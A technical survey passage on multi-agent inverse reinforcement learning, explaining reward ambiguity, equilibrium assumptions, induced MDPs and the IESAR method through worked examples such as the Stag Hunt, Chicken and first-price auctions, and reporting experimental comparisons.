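# Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning: inferring the rewards of agents that influence each other

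## Inferring one agent's reward, and games between several agents

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with observed behaviour, assumes that it is optimal or nearly so, and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

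Multi-agent IRL, or joint reward inference, infers the rewards of several agents that affect each other, such as drivers on the same roads. The best route for one driver depends on where the others go, so the observer also needs an assumption about how the agents' choices depend on each other. Most work assumes some kind of equilibrium, while some assumes that one agent leads and the others respond. This section starts with the single-agent problem because all its ambiguities carry over to the multi-agent one.

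### One agent acting over time

A Markov decision process (MDP) models one agent acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step later worth $\gamma$ times as much. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from a given starting state:

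$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The quantity $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if, in every state $s$, it takes only actions that maximize $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$.

For example, a robot is always either in a hall or on a charging dock. In each place it can stay or move to the other, and moves never fail. It earns 1 for every step it stays on the dock and 0 for everything else, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The best policy is to go to the dock and stay there. Starting on the dock, this policy is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Starting in the hall, it is worth 1, because the robot spends the first step getting to the dock. Staying in the hall for one step before going to the dock is worth 0.5, and so is leaving the dock and coming straight back. The right action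 therefore beats the wrong one by 0.5 in the hall and by 1.5 on the dock.

Now hide the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed IRL as this problem: given an MDP without its reward function, and observed optimal behaviour, extract the reward. They began by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is optimal, which later authors call the feasible reward set. When rewards depend only on the state, and $a_1$ stands for the action that the policy takes, the condition is

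$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

The term $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the value function of the observed policy, and the inequality requires $a_1$ to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the inequality directly from the definition of an optimal action.

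The robot's rewards depend on actions too, but the same reasoning gives its feasible reward set by hand. Write $h_s$ and $h_m$ for the rewards of staying and moving in the hall, and $d_s$ and $d_m$ for the same on the dock. Under the observed policy the dock is worth $2d_s$ and the hall $h_m+d_s$. Comparing each action with its alternative leaves two conditions:

$$h_m+d_s \ge 2h_s, \qquad 3d_s \ge 2d_m+h_m.$$

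Two inequalities on four unknowns rule out very little. All of the following reward functions pass.

| State and action | True reward | Constant | Rescaled | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall, move | 0 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Dock, stay | 1 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Dock, move | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

A constant reward makes every policy equally good, including the observed one. Rescaling multiplies every value by ten, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The shaped reward adds $g(s)-\gamma g(s')$ to the reward of each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $g(s)$ can be any number chosen for each state; the table uses $g=0$ for the hall and $g=4$ for the dock. In the discounted sum over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $g$ of the starting state, so every policy's value rises by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the same, even though the shaped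 reward gives 4 for leaving the dock and only 3 for staying.

Normalising the rewards removes only some of this ambiguity. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. This removes the freedom to rescale, but they point out that the uniform reward (1/4 in each row, for the robot) still fits the observed policy. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed a heuristic, which is to choose a feasible reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as widely as possible. A linear program can find one. If the robot's rewards must lie between −1 and 1, maximising the summed gaps between right and wrong actions gives a reasonable reward that is not the true one: 1 for staying on the dock, −1 for leaving it and −1 for staying in the hall. The reward for entering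 the dock cancels out of the sum, so the heuristic does not determine it.

Failing to recover the expert's reward hardly matters if the goal is only to imitate the expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proved that its algorithm performs close to the expert's level, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

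### Noisy choices

People and machines make mistakes, and the usual model of this is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely without being certain:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

$\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows its choices approach optimality. A related method, maximum entropy IRL, applies the exponential to whole trajectories, so that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*).

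Suppose the robot knows the values above and picks actions by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$. The odds in favour of the right action are then $e^{0.5}$ in the hall and $e^{1.5}$ on the dock, so the robot enters the dock about 62% of the time and stays there about 82% of the time. An observer who records enough choices can estimate these odds and take their logarithms to recover the gaps in value between the two actions, 0.5 in the hall and 1.5 on the dock. This works because the robot makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more value. If the robot always took the right action, the observer could learn only which action is better in each place.

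Some of the ambiguity goes away. The constant reward would produce a 50–50 split, which the data now contradict. The rescaled reward is also ruled out if the observer knows $\beta$; otherwise, ten times the reward with $\beta = 0.1$ fits equally well. But shaping, or adding the same constant to every reward, doesn't change the gaps, so no amount of data from this one environment can rule out either. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao and colleagues with the conditions for identifying a single agent's reward up to a constant. In the 2025 version of the paper, they note that these conditions require demonstrations from at least two environments with the same reward but different dynamics.

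Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much noise in a demonstrator's behaviour can help an observer infer its reward. They simulated demonstrators in 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards, and computed exactly how much probability a Bayesian observer would place on the true reward. With demonstrations of 30 steps, a Boltzmann demonstrator with $\beta = 10$ was more informative than a perfectly rational one, and two kinds of systematically biased demonstrator did better still. They also proved that Boltzmann behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect rationality, because a rational agent sometimes acts identically under every candidate reward. These gains depend on the observer having the right model of the demonstrator's mistakes. When the observer treated a systematically biased demonstrator as merely noisy,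 inference could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations.

### Several agents at once

A Markov game is an MDP with several agents. In each state, all the agents act at the same time, and the list of their actions is the joint action. The next state and each agent's reward $R^i(s,a^1,\dots,a^n)$ depend on the current state and the joint action. Each agent has its own policy and randomises independently of the others.

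The simplest Markov game has one state and lasts one round, so a table of payoffs describes it completely. Freihaut and Ramponi use a version of the Stag Hunt in which two hunters each go after a stag or a hare and get nothing unless they choose the same animal. (In the more familiar version, a hunter who chooses the hare alone still gets it.) The first number in each cell is player 1's reward.

| | Player 2: Stag | Player 2: Hare |
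|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Stag | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Hare | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected reward given the others' policies. If player 2 plays Stag with probability $q$, player 1 earns on average $3q$ from Stag and $1-q$ from Hare. Stag is therefore the best response when $q$ is above 1/4 and Hare is when $q$ is below 1/4. Player 1 is indifferent when $q$ equals 1/4.

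In a Nash equilibrium every agent's policy is a best response to the others'. For a Markov game this means that in every state $s$, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi^i$,

$$V^{i}_{(\pi^{i*},\,\pi^{-i*})}(s)\;\ge\;V^{i}_{(\pi^{i},\,\pi^{-i*})}(s),$$

where the stars mark the equilibrium policies and $-i$ stands for everyone except $i$. The Stag Hunt has three: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or both hunt stag with probability 1/4. They pay each player 3, 1 and 0.75. A single agent's optimal policies, by contrast, all have the same value, and much of single-agent IRL relies on that.

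Correlated equilibrium drops the requirement that agents randomise independently. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) gives the example of a traffic light, a device that draws a joint action at random and shows each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can expect to gain by doing something other than what the device recommends. For example, suppose a coin toss sends both hunters after the stag or both after the hare. Each hunter knows that the other has the same signal, so switching would reduce their payoff from 3 to 0 after a Stag signal and from 1 to 0 after a Hare signal. Neither deviates, and each earns 2 on average. No pair of independent policies produces this pattern, because two hunters who each tossed their own coin would choose different animals half the time. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated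 equilibrium, but the coin toss shows that some correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

Joint reward inference also often assumes either a quantal response equilibrium, in which the agents follow the Boltzmann rule instead of best responding exactly, or a leader-follower game, in which one agent commits to a policy before the other chooses.

### Why a reward and not a copy

Inferred rewards should predict how the hunters behave with new partners or in new surroundings, whereas a record of their actions is only enough to reproduce what they did. If a hunter who chased stags with a reliable partner gets a new partner who goes after hares nine times out of ten, Stag will earn 0.3 on average and Hare 0.9. Someone who knows the payoffs will therefore predict Hare, while someone who only copies the hunter's past behaviour will still predict Stag.

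Waugh and colleagues tested this in a simulated rush hour. Seven drivers each chose one of four routes home, giving more than 16,000 joint outcomes, and cared mostly about travel time and a little about petrol. The researchers fitted a model based on the drivers' utilities, then changed the game and predicted what the drivers would do. They scored predictions by log loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to what happened. When a new highway was added, the model's loss was 3.09, against 4.18 for a logistic regression on the same features. Its advantage was smaller when the change was an eighth driver, a fuel shortage or roadworks. Guessing uniformly scores about 6.8, and the true distribution about 2.7. Copying the observed route frequencies could not predict traffic on the new highway, because the highway was not in the original data. The experiment used one artificial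 game and a modest baseline, but it tested whether inferred rewards transfer to changed games, which matters if transfer is the reason for inferring them.

A reward function that fits the observed behavior can still predict the wrong behavior when the environment changes. The true reward and the shaped reward in the table are indistinguishable in the original environment, but their predictions differ if the robot's dock has a door that locks behind it, so that trying to move leaves the robot where it is. Under the true reward, the robot stays put and collects 1 per step. Under the shaped reward, staying put earns 3 per step and pushing against the locked door earns 4, so an observer who had settled on that reward would predict that the robot pushes forever.

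*MA-UITD* (2026), which presents a method for joint reward inference from recorded behaviour, warns that reward estimates for states that no one visited depend largely on regularisation and the choice of function approximator. Shah and colleagues had a similar problem when they inferred forbidden areas from 20 trajectories on a 6-by-6 grid. Their algorithm correctly marked the water tiles as off limits, but also marked several ordinary tiles that nobody had happened to cross.

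### From traffic lights to feasible sets

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) introduced the multi-agent problem with four traffic signals under a central controller. Each signal had 81 possible traffic conditions and four settings. Together they had about 40 million joint conditions, too many for a single linear program, so the researchers inferred each signal's reward separately and had the controller optimise the sum. The controller kept queues shorter than the hand-written rules that supplied the demonstrations did. This was not a game, because the signals had a common coordinator and no signal had to anticipate the others' choices.

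A year later, Waugh and colleagues introduced strategic behaviour in one-shot games, replacing optimality with the requirement that agents have little to gain by deviating. According to Freihaut and Ramponi, Lin and colleagues took up zero-sum Markov games in 2014 and several other equilibrium concepts in 2018, and Yu and colleagues extended maximum entropy IRL to Markov games in 2019. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), split a problem with N agents into N single-agent problems. A systematic review from the same year, also titled *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), found that most methods for handling noise and bias extended maximum entropy IRL, and that many of the successful equilibrium concepts generalised the Nash equilibrium.

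Theory developed more slowly than the algorithms, and in 2025, fifteen years after the traffic-signal work, Freihaut and Ramponi were still asking how to define multi-agent IRL rigorously. Their answer extended the feasible reward set to Markov games. They found that the set for a single observed equilibrium can include rewards that turn the original game into a different one.

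## How mutual influence changes reward inference

Suppose a second robot, the guard, joins the robot from the previous section and can stand in the doorway to the charging dock. Whenever the first robot is in the hall, the guard either blocks the doorway or stands aside. If the first robot tries to enter while the guard is blocking, it bumps into the guard, loses 1 and stays in the hall. The observer doesn't know the reward $d$ that the first robot earns per step on the dock.

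The observer sees the robot stay in the hall, step after step. Without a guard, this would mean that $d$ is zero or negative. Now let the guard block with probability $q$. An attempt to enter loses $q$ on average. With probability $1-q$ it puts the robot on the dock, which is worth $2d$ from the next step on, or $d$ after discounting. Staying in the hall is therefore optimal whenever $(1-q)d \le q$, or

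$$d \le \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The same robot behaviour puts different limits on the dock's reward, depending on how often the guard blocks. If the guard blocks half the time, the behaviour shows only that the reward is at most 1 per step, but if the guard blocks nine times in ten, the reward could be as high as 9.

The observer therefore needs the guard's policy to infer the robot's reward. That policy depends on the guard's own reward and on what the guard expects the robot to do. For example, the guard may gain reward for each entry it prevents and lose a little for standing in the doorway, so that blocking is worthwhile only if the robot is likely to try to enter. The robot's behaviour in turn depends on the reward the observer is trying to infer, so the inference is circular.

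In single-agent IRL, "optimal" has a fixed meaning once the environment is given. With several agents, each agent's optimal policy depends on the others' policies, so an equilibrium concept has to replace optimality, as Yu, Song and Ermon explain in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) describes the task as finding rewards that explain both how each agent behaves and how the agents coordinate.

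### The induced MDP

One way to break the circle is to hold everyone else's policy fixed. For the remaining player, the Markov game then becomes an ordinary MDP, which Fu and colleagues call the induced MDP. Its transitions and rewards are averages over what the others do:

$$P^{\pi^{-i}}(s'\mid s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a^i,a^{-i})\prod_{j\ne i}\pi^j(a^j\mid s),$$

$$R^{\pi^{-i}}(s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}R^i(s,a^i,a^{-i})\prod_{j\ne i}\pi^j(a^j\mid s).$$

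The product is the probability that the other agents choose the actions $a^{-i}$. If the guard blocks 40% of the time, the robot's induced MDP replaces the guard with a door that opens with probability 0.6 and gives an average reward of −0.4 for trying it. With $d=1$, the hall is now worth 0.25 to the robot instead of 1, and entering is still the right choice.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is optimal in the MDP that the others induce. An observer who knows all the policies can therefore build the induced MDP for each agent and apply any single-agent method to it.

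Errors in one agent's estimated policy now cause errors in another agent's inferred reward. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the error in the induced transitions is at most the error in the other player's estimated policy plus the largest error in the estimated joint transitions. The effect on the inferred reward can be much larger. For example, if the guard blocks 95% of the time but the observer estimates 90%, the observer will put the upper limit on $d$ at 9 instead of 19.

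Using the induced MDP also assumes that every agent expects exactly what the others do. The averages use the policies that the others actually followed, but the robot acts on what it expects the guard to do. If the robot stays in the hall while the guard rarely blocks, it may have little use for the dock, or it may overestimate how often the guard blocks. The assumption rules out the second explanation. The method in *MA-UITD* makes this assumption by setting each agent's beliefs to the others' observed behaviour, and leaves inferring beliefs and rewards together to future work. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* drops the assumption because agents may be meeting for the first time. Its agents start with a set of candidate reward profiles for their teammates and update their beliefs as they watch.

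*MA-UITD* analysed five pairs of mice that got a reward only if both went to the same zone. With training, one mouse in each pair became a leader and the other a follower. The followers' inferred rewards rose steeply when the partner was close, while the leaders' depended mostly on their own location. The researchers interpreted this as the follower being motivated to stay near the leader. But a mouse that cares only about the task's reward, and expects its partner to choose the zone, would also stay close. The inferred reward had separate terms for each animal's position and for the distance between them, but none for both being in the same zone, so the distance term may reflect the task's reward.

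### More unknowns than the behaviour can settle

Even when the other agents' policies are known perfectly, an agent's reward can have more entries than the policy used to infer it. For two players with state set $S$ and action sets $A$ and $B$, a reward over joint actions has $|S|\times|A|\times|B|$ entries, while player 1's policy has only $|S|\times|A|$.

Take one state and three actions for each player. Player 1's reward table has nine unknown entries. Suppose that player 1 follows the Boltzmann rule with a known $\beta$, and that the observer knows player 2's policy exactly. Player 1's behaviour consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it contains two independent ratios. The logarithm of each ratio, divided by $\beta$, gives the difference between two averaged payoffs:

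$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi^1(a)}{\pi^1(a')}=\sum_{b}\pi^2(b)\,\big[R^1(a,b)-R^1(a',b)\big].$$

That gives two equations for nine unknowns. A single agent choosing among three actions in one state would also give two equations, but for only three unknown rewards, so the rewards would be determined up to a constant added to all of them. Here seven degrees of freedom remain, and more data will not reduce them, because it reduces sampling noise but adds no equations. If player 1 best responds exactly, the observer learns even less, because the observed behavior gives inequalities instead of equations.

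Adding players makes each player's reward table grow exponentially, while the evidence from each player stays the same size. In the rush-hour game of the previous section, an unrestricted reward table for one driver would have 16,384 entries, but that driver's choices among four routes give only three ratios. The researchers could still make useful predictions because they assumed that drivers cared about a few features, so they had to estimate only the weights on those features.

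Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that, without further structure, the data can identify only the averaged reward of the induced MDP. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) arrives at the same number of constraints through its algorithm, MAMQL. MAMQL first learns the value of each agent's own actions, averaged over the other agents' policies, which gives $|S|\times|A|$ constraints on the agent's reward over joint actions. It then fits a joint reward that satisfies these constraints as well as possible, using a regularisation term to choose among the many that do.

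### Is the multi-agent treatment worth the trouble?

If only an averaged reward can be inferred from the data, single-agent IRL may be good enough. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) examines this question under the assumption that the observer already knows both players' policies. The single-agent method therefore had the correct induced transitions, so any remaining weakness would have another cause.

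The game takes place on a 4-by-5 grid, where players A and B each try to carry a ball into the opponent's goal. When both land on the same square, the ball changes hands with probability 0.6. The players' positions and possession of the ball define 800 states. The game is zero-sum, and both players follow minimax policies, so each makes its worst possible outcome as good as it can. In the harder version, the player with the ball can also shoot from any square, with a chance of scoring that depends on the square. The observer has to infer A's reward, including those chances.

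Both methods started from a Gaussian prior over rewards and chose the most probable reward that met their constraints. The single-agent method required A's policy to be optimal in A's induced MDP, while the multi-agent method required that neither player could gain by deviating. Lin and colleagues tried three priors: a weak one that encoded only that having the ball is good, a medium one that placed the goals somewhere in the end columns, and a strong one that specified the goal squares but not the shooting chances.

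In the comparison, player A used the rewards from single-agent inference and player B used those from multi-agent inference. Each player computed a minimax policy for its rewards, and the two played 5,000 simulated rounds against each other. The game favours neither side, so if the rewards were equally good, B should have won about half of the rounds that had a winner.

| Prior | B's share of decided rounds (exchange probability 0.6) |
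|---|---|
| Weak | 100% |
| Medium | 63.23% |
| Strong | 100% |

With exchange probabilities of 0 and 1, the medium prior gave 77.13% and 62.30% respectively, and the other two stayed at 100%. Oddly, the advantage shrank with the medium prior but was total with both a worse and a better one, which Lin and colleagues don't explain. They suggest that single-agent inference fails to capture information about the equilibrium. A more specific reading is that the multi-agent method also used B's behaviour as evidence about A's reward, which it could do because B's reward in a zero-sum game is the negative of A's. The single-agent method ignored that evidence. An observer who doesn't know how the two rewards are related couldn't use B's behaviour this way.

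Haynam and colleagues ran a newer comparison in games that are not zero-sum. In Gems, two agents earn 1 for each gem of their own colour and 6 for purple gems, which they can collect only when both are standing on purple gems at once. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare soup together. In the highway task, four cars cross an intersection, gaining 2 for arriving and losing 4 for a collision. The single-agent method was IQ-Learn, which inferred each agent's reward and policy separately. A joint version of IQ-Learn received every agent's actions.

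| Method | Gems (per agent) | Overcooked | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| IQ-Learn, separate | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| IQ-Learn, joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

The separate learners never delivered a soup. Multi-agent methods don't always do better than single-agent ones, though. MA-AIRL, an adversarial multi-agent method, did worse than separate IQ-Learn on two of the three tasks. Splitting the problem up did not cause the separate learners' failure, since MAMQL also solves one single-agent problem per agent. But each of MAMQL's problems averages over what the other agents are currently doing. The ranking was much the same in the tests of *MA-UITD*, which averages over the others' behaviour in a similar way. On a version of Gems where half the demonstrations were cooperative and half competitive,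 MA-UITD earned 2.95 per agent, MAMQL 2.59 and MA-AIRL 0.52, against 3.58 for the expert. MA-AIRL learned only the competitive behaviour.

Ignoring the other agent harms reward inference most when the two agents have to avoid each other. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, studied a learner that infers an expert's reward while interacting with that expert. One of their baselines applied conventional maximum likelihood IRL to demonstrations in which the expert had been responding to the learner's initial, untrained behaviour. They computed policies for both parties from the inferred rewards and scored them by the true ones. When a robot and a human had to navigate around each other, the robot scored −101.45 and the human −41.40, compared with −20.22 and −12.98 for policies computed from the true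 rewards. In a StarCraft scenario where both agents had the same goal, the gap was small, with a score of 17.56 using the inferred rewards and 19.01 using the true ones.

Their third result comes from a game in which two cooperating agents try to hide from an adversary which of two landmarks is the target. The cooperating agents scored 13.09 with the rewards inferred by conventional IRL and 5.03 with the true rewards. The higher score is weak evidence of how they would do against the real adversary, because they earned it against a worse one. The adversary produced by the inferred reward scored −22.19, while the one produced by the true reward scored −18.91.

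These demonstrations came from an expert facing a partner that would later change, so the baseline was at a disadvantage beyond its single-agent design. The disadvantage is realistic, though, because demonstrations show how someone behaves towards the partners they had at the time.

### One single-agent problem per player

Fu and colleagues turned the induced MDP into a general method, the inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction (IESAR). Earlier methods typically alternated between updating the rewards and solving the whole game for an equilibrium, which is expensive and gets harder with every added player. IESAR never solves the game:

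1. Estimate every player's policy from the demonstrations, for example by training a model to predict each player's actions.
2. For each player $i$, fix the other players at their estimated policies and form the induced MDP.
3. Run single-agent IRL on player $i$'s behaviour in that MDP, and keep the resulting reward $\hat R^i$.

In one-shot games, the method can skip the first step and use the demonstrations directly, but in longer games it needs the estimated policies to simulate how the other agents would act.

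The single-agent tools must satisfy a condition called utility matching. Under every reward function the observer allows, a policy trained on the inferred reward must earn within $\varepsilon$ of what the demonstrator earns. This condition rules out inferring a constant reward. Many standard methods meet it, including Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning and several forms of maximum entropy IRL.

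Given utility matching, the first theorem about IESAR states that in every Markov game, the observed policies are an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium under the inferred rewards. Their Nash gap is at most $\varepsilon$, so no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. This follows because a Nash equilibrium is defined by comparing each player's policy with alternatives while the other players' policies stay fixed, which is the same comparison as in that player's induced MDP. The game doesn't need to have a unique equilibrium.

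This guarantee is modest because it concerns the old behaviour under the new rewards. A user of the rewards usually wants to know whether players trained on the inferred rewards will behave sensibly under the true ones. Fu and colleagues address this with strong rationality, a criterion from Waugh and colleagues. A set of policies is $\varepsilon$-strongly rational if its Nash gap exceeds that of the demonstrations by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the true rewards are within the allowed class. Covering the whole class is appropriate because the observer doesn't know the true rewards.

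The second theorem proves this for one-shot games. If each of the $N$ players trains on its inferred reward in its induced MDP, the trained policies together are $2N\varepsilon$-strongly rational. If the demonstrations were a $\delta$-equilibrium of the true rewards, the trained policies form a $(2N\varepsilon+\delta)$-equilibrium. For example, with four players, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0$, no player could gain more than 0.08 by deviating.

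The proof replaces the demonstrated policies with the trained ones, one player at a time. Each replacement changes any player's expected reward by at most $\varepsilon$, so all $N$ replacements together change it by at most $N\varepsilon$. The best return a player could get by deviating changes by at most $(N-1)\varepsilon$, because the other $N-1$ players' policies have changed. Adding these two limits gives the bound.

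This argument works only if the players cannot affect each other's dynamics. In a one-shot game, replacing player 2's policy only changes the weights in player 1's averaged reward, and utility matching accounts for this change if the allowed class contains all such averages. In a Markov game, the replacement also changes which states player 1 reaches. Player 1's trained policy matched the demonstrations in the states that player 2's old policy led to, and it may be useless in other states. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition "is rarely true in a Markov game".

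Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner can match an expert's visible behaviour exactly and still leave agents with much to gain by disobeying it. They consider a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns to recommend actions by imitating an expert mediator. In the game they construct, the recommendations keep everyone on one path, and the learner imitates the expert perfectly along it. If one agent ignores a recommendation at the start, the game moves to states that the demonstrations never visit. The expert would have recommended good actions there, but the learner can't infer them from the demonstrations, so the amount an agent can gain by disobeying grows in proportion to the length of the game. Even unlimited demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help. Tang and colleagues recover a useful guarantee if the demonstrations cover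 all the states, or if the learner can ask the expert what it would do in the states that deviations reach.

Estimated policies are a further source of error. If each player's estimated policy is off by at most $c$ in total variation (half the summed differences between action probabilities), and no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, a third theorem by Fu and colleagues bounds the extra loss in utility matching by

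$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}\,N c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For two players, rewards of at most 1 and a 1% error, the bound is 0.16 when $\gamma=0.5$. When $\gamma=0.9$, it is 4, and a player can earn at most 10 in total. This is the worst case, but it explains why small imitation errors can matter in long games.

### Keep-Away: a test outside the guarantee

Fu and colleagues tested IESAR on Keep-Away, a game in which the players do affect each other's dynamics. Player 1 tries to reach a landmark and player 2 tries to push it away. They trained expert policies for both, inferred rewards from the experts' behaviour, and measured everything under the true rewards. (They call the Nash gap "regret".)

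| | Nash gap | Player 1's return | Player 2's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.011 | −3.84 | 0.045 |
| Random policies | 41.3 | −37.5 | −4.13 |
| Copying the experts' actions | 0.032 | −3.87 | −0.030 |
| MA-GAIL | 0.033 | −3.94 | 0.155 |
| IESAR | 0.067 | −6.50 | −0.122 |

MA-GAIL is an adversarial method that solves for an equilibrium as it learns. Fu and colleagues call copying, MA-GAIL and IESAR roughly equivalent as measured by the Nash gap. They find it remarkable that IESAR works at all when the conditions for its strong guarantee don't hold.

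Under IESAR, however, player 1's return fell well short of the expert's −3.84, with a standard deviation of 1.90 over ten runs, while the two other methods nearly matched the expert. A small Nash gap means the players are close to an equilibrium, but a game can have several equilibria, and player 1 may do worse in one than in another. The gap may also have been larger than estimated. The researchers estimated it by training each player further and recording the improvement, so they would have missed any profitable deviation that the training failed to find.

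### One row of the payoff table

The reward that IESAR infers for a player cannot depend on what the other players do, because the induced MDP averages over their actions. In a one-shot game, player 1's payoffs form a table with one row for each action of the opponent. If the opponent always plays the same action, single-agent inference can recover at most that row, and if the opponent randomises, at most a weighted average of the rows.

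Fu and colleagues demonstrate this with Chicken, in which two drivers head for the same intersection and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −10. The demonstration uses the equilibrium in which player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight.

IESAR inferred rewards that depend only on each player's own action. Player 1 gets 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, while player 2 gets 0.267 for going straight, even in a crash, and −0.233 for swerving. Under these rewards the demonstrated behaviour is an equilibrium with a Nash gap of exactly zero, so the inference succeeded by the usual standards. But the rewards remove the conflict between the drivers, because their preferred actions are compatible. Fu and colleagues describe the result as a cooperative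 game.

Player 1 faced only an opponent who went straight, so the demonstration gave evidence about how player 1 compares swerving (−1) with crashing (−10), but not about what player 1 would do if the other driver swerved. Against a driver who always swerves, the true payoffs favour going straight (1) over swerving (0), but the inferred reward still predicts that player 1 will swerve.

The problem remains when the opponent plays randomly. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight 10% of the time. Against such an opponent, the average reward is $0.9\times0+0.1\times(-1)=-0.1$ for swerving and $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-10)=-0.1$ for going straight. The observer sees every combination of actions, including crashes, but learns only that the two averages are equal, which would also be true if every outcome had the same reward.

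### Playing against someone new

Strong rationality allows all this, because it only asks whether the players would behave well among themselves. Fu and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, player-agnostic rationality. An inferred reward $\hat R^i$ is $\varepsilon$-player-agnostic if, for every player $i$ and for every policy $\pi^{-i}$ that the others might adopt,

$$\Big|\max_{\pi^i}\hat R^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-\max_{\pi^i}R^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\Big|<\varepsilon,$$

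where $R^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})$ is player $i$'s expected return under the true reward. The best that the player can achieve against any opponents must be almost the same under both rewards.

The reward that IESAR inferred in Chicken does not meet the definition of a player-agnostic reward. Player 1's best true payoff is 1 against a driver who swerves and −1 against one who goes straight, while the inferred reward gives 0.255 in both cases, and no rescaling can make a constant match payoffs that vary. The definition also has a gap, since it compares the best returns but not the actions that achieve them. Exchanging player 1's payoffs for swerving and going straight would leave every best return unchanged but reverse every predicted action, so a player-agnostic reward is informative only if it also fits the observed behaviour.

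One way to get such a reward is to watch the same agent with different partners. Suppose player 1 in Chicken follows the Boltzmann rule with a known $\beta$, so the observer can calculate from player 1's choices how much better going straight is than swerving, on average. Let this advantage be $x$ when the other driver swerves and $y$ when the other driver goes straight. With a partner who goes straight 10% of the time, the observer finds that $0.9x+0.1y=0$. With one who does so 20% of the time, the observer finds that $0.8x+0.2y=-1$. The solution is $x=1$ and $y=-9$, which are the true differences. Each partner with a different mix of actions gives another equation in the same unknowns, and with enough of these equations the observer can solve for each unknown.

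Fu and colleagues suggest this approach but test a simpler one, which is to restrict the possible rewards until only one fits. Auctions suit the simpler approach well because the rules determine who wins and who pays, so only the value each bidder places on the item is unknown.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose a bidder faces one rival whose bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50. A bid of $b$ wins with probability $b/50$, so a bidder with valuation $v$ expects to gain $(v-b)\,b/50$, which is largest at $b=v/2$. An observer who sees a bid of 30 can therefore infer a valuation of 60. If a new rival never bids above 20, an observer who knows the valuation will predict a bid of 20, which always wins and gains 40, while someone who copies the old behaviour will bid 30 and gain 30.

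The experiment used four simulated bidders with average valuations of 1.0, 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0. When IESAR inferred only the valuations, its estimates came close to the true averages in first-price, second-price and generalised second-price auctions (the last is a format for selling advertising slots on search pages). The transfer test used a first-price auction and lowered the average valuations of player 1's three rivals by 1. Player 1 had to bid against these weaker rivals using what the observer had learned from the original auction.

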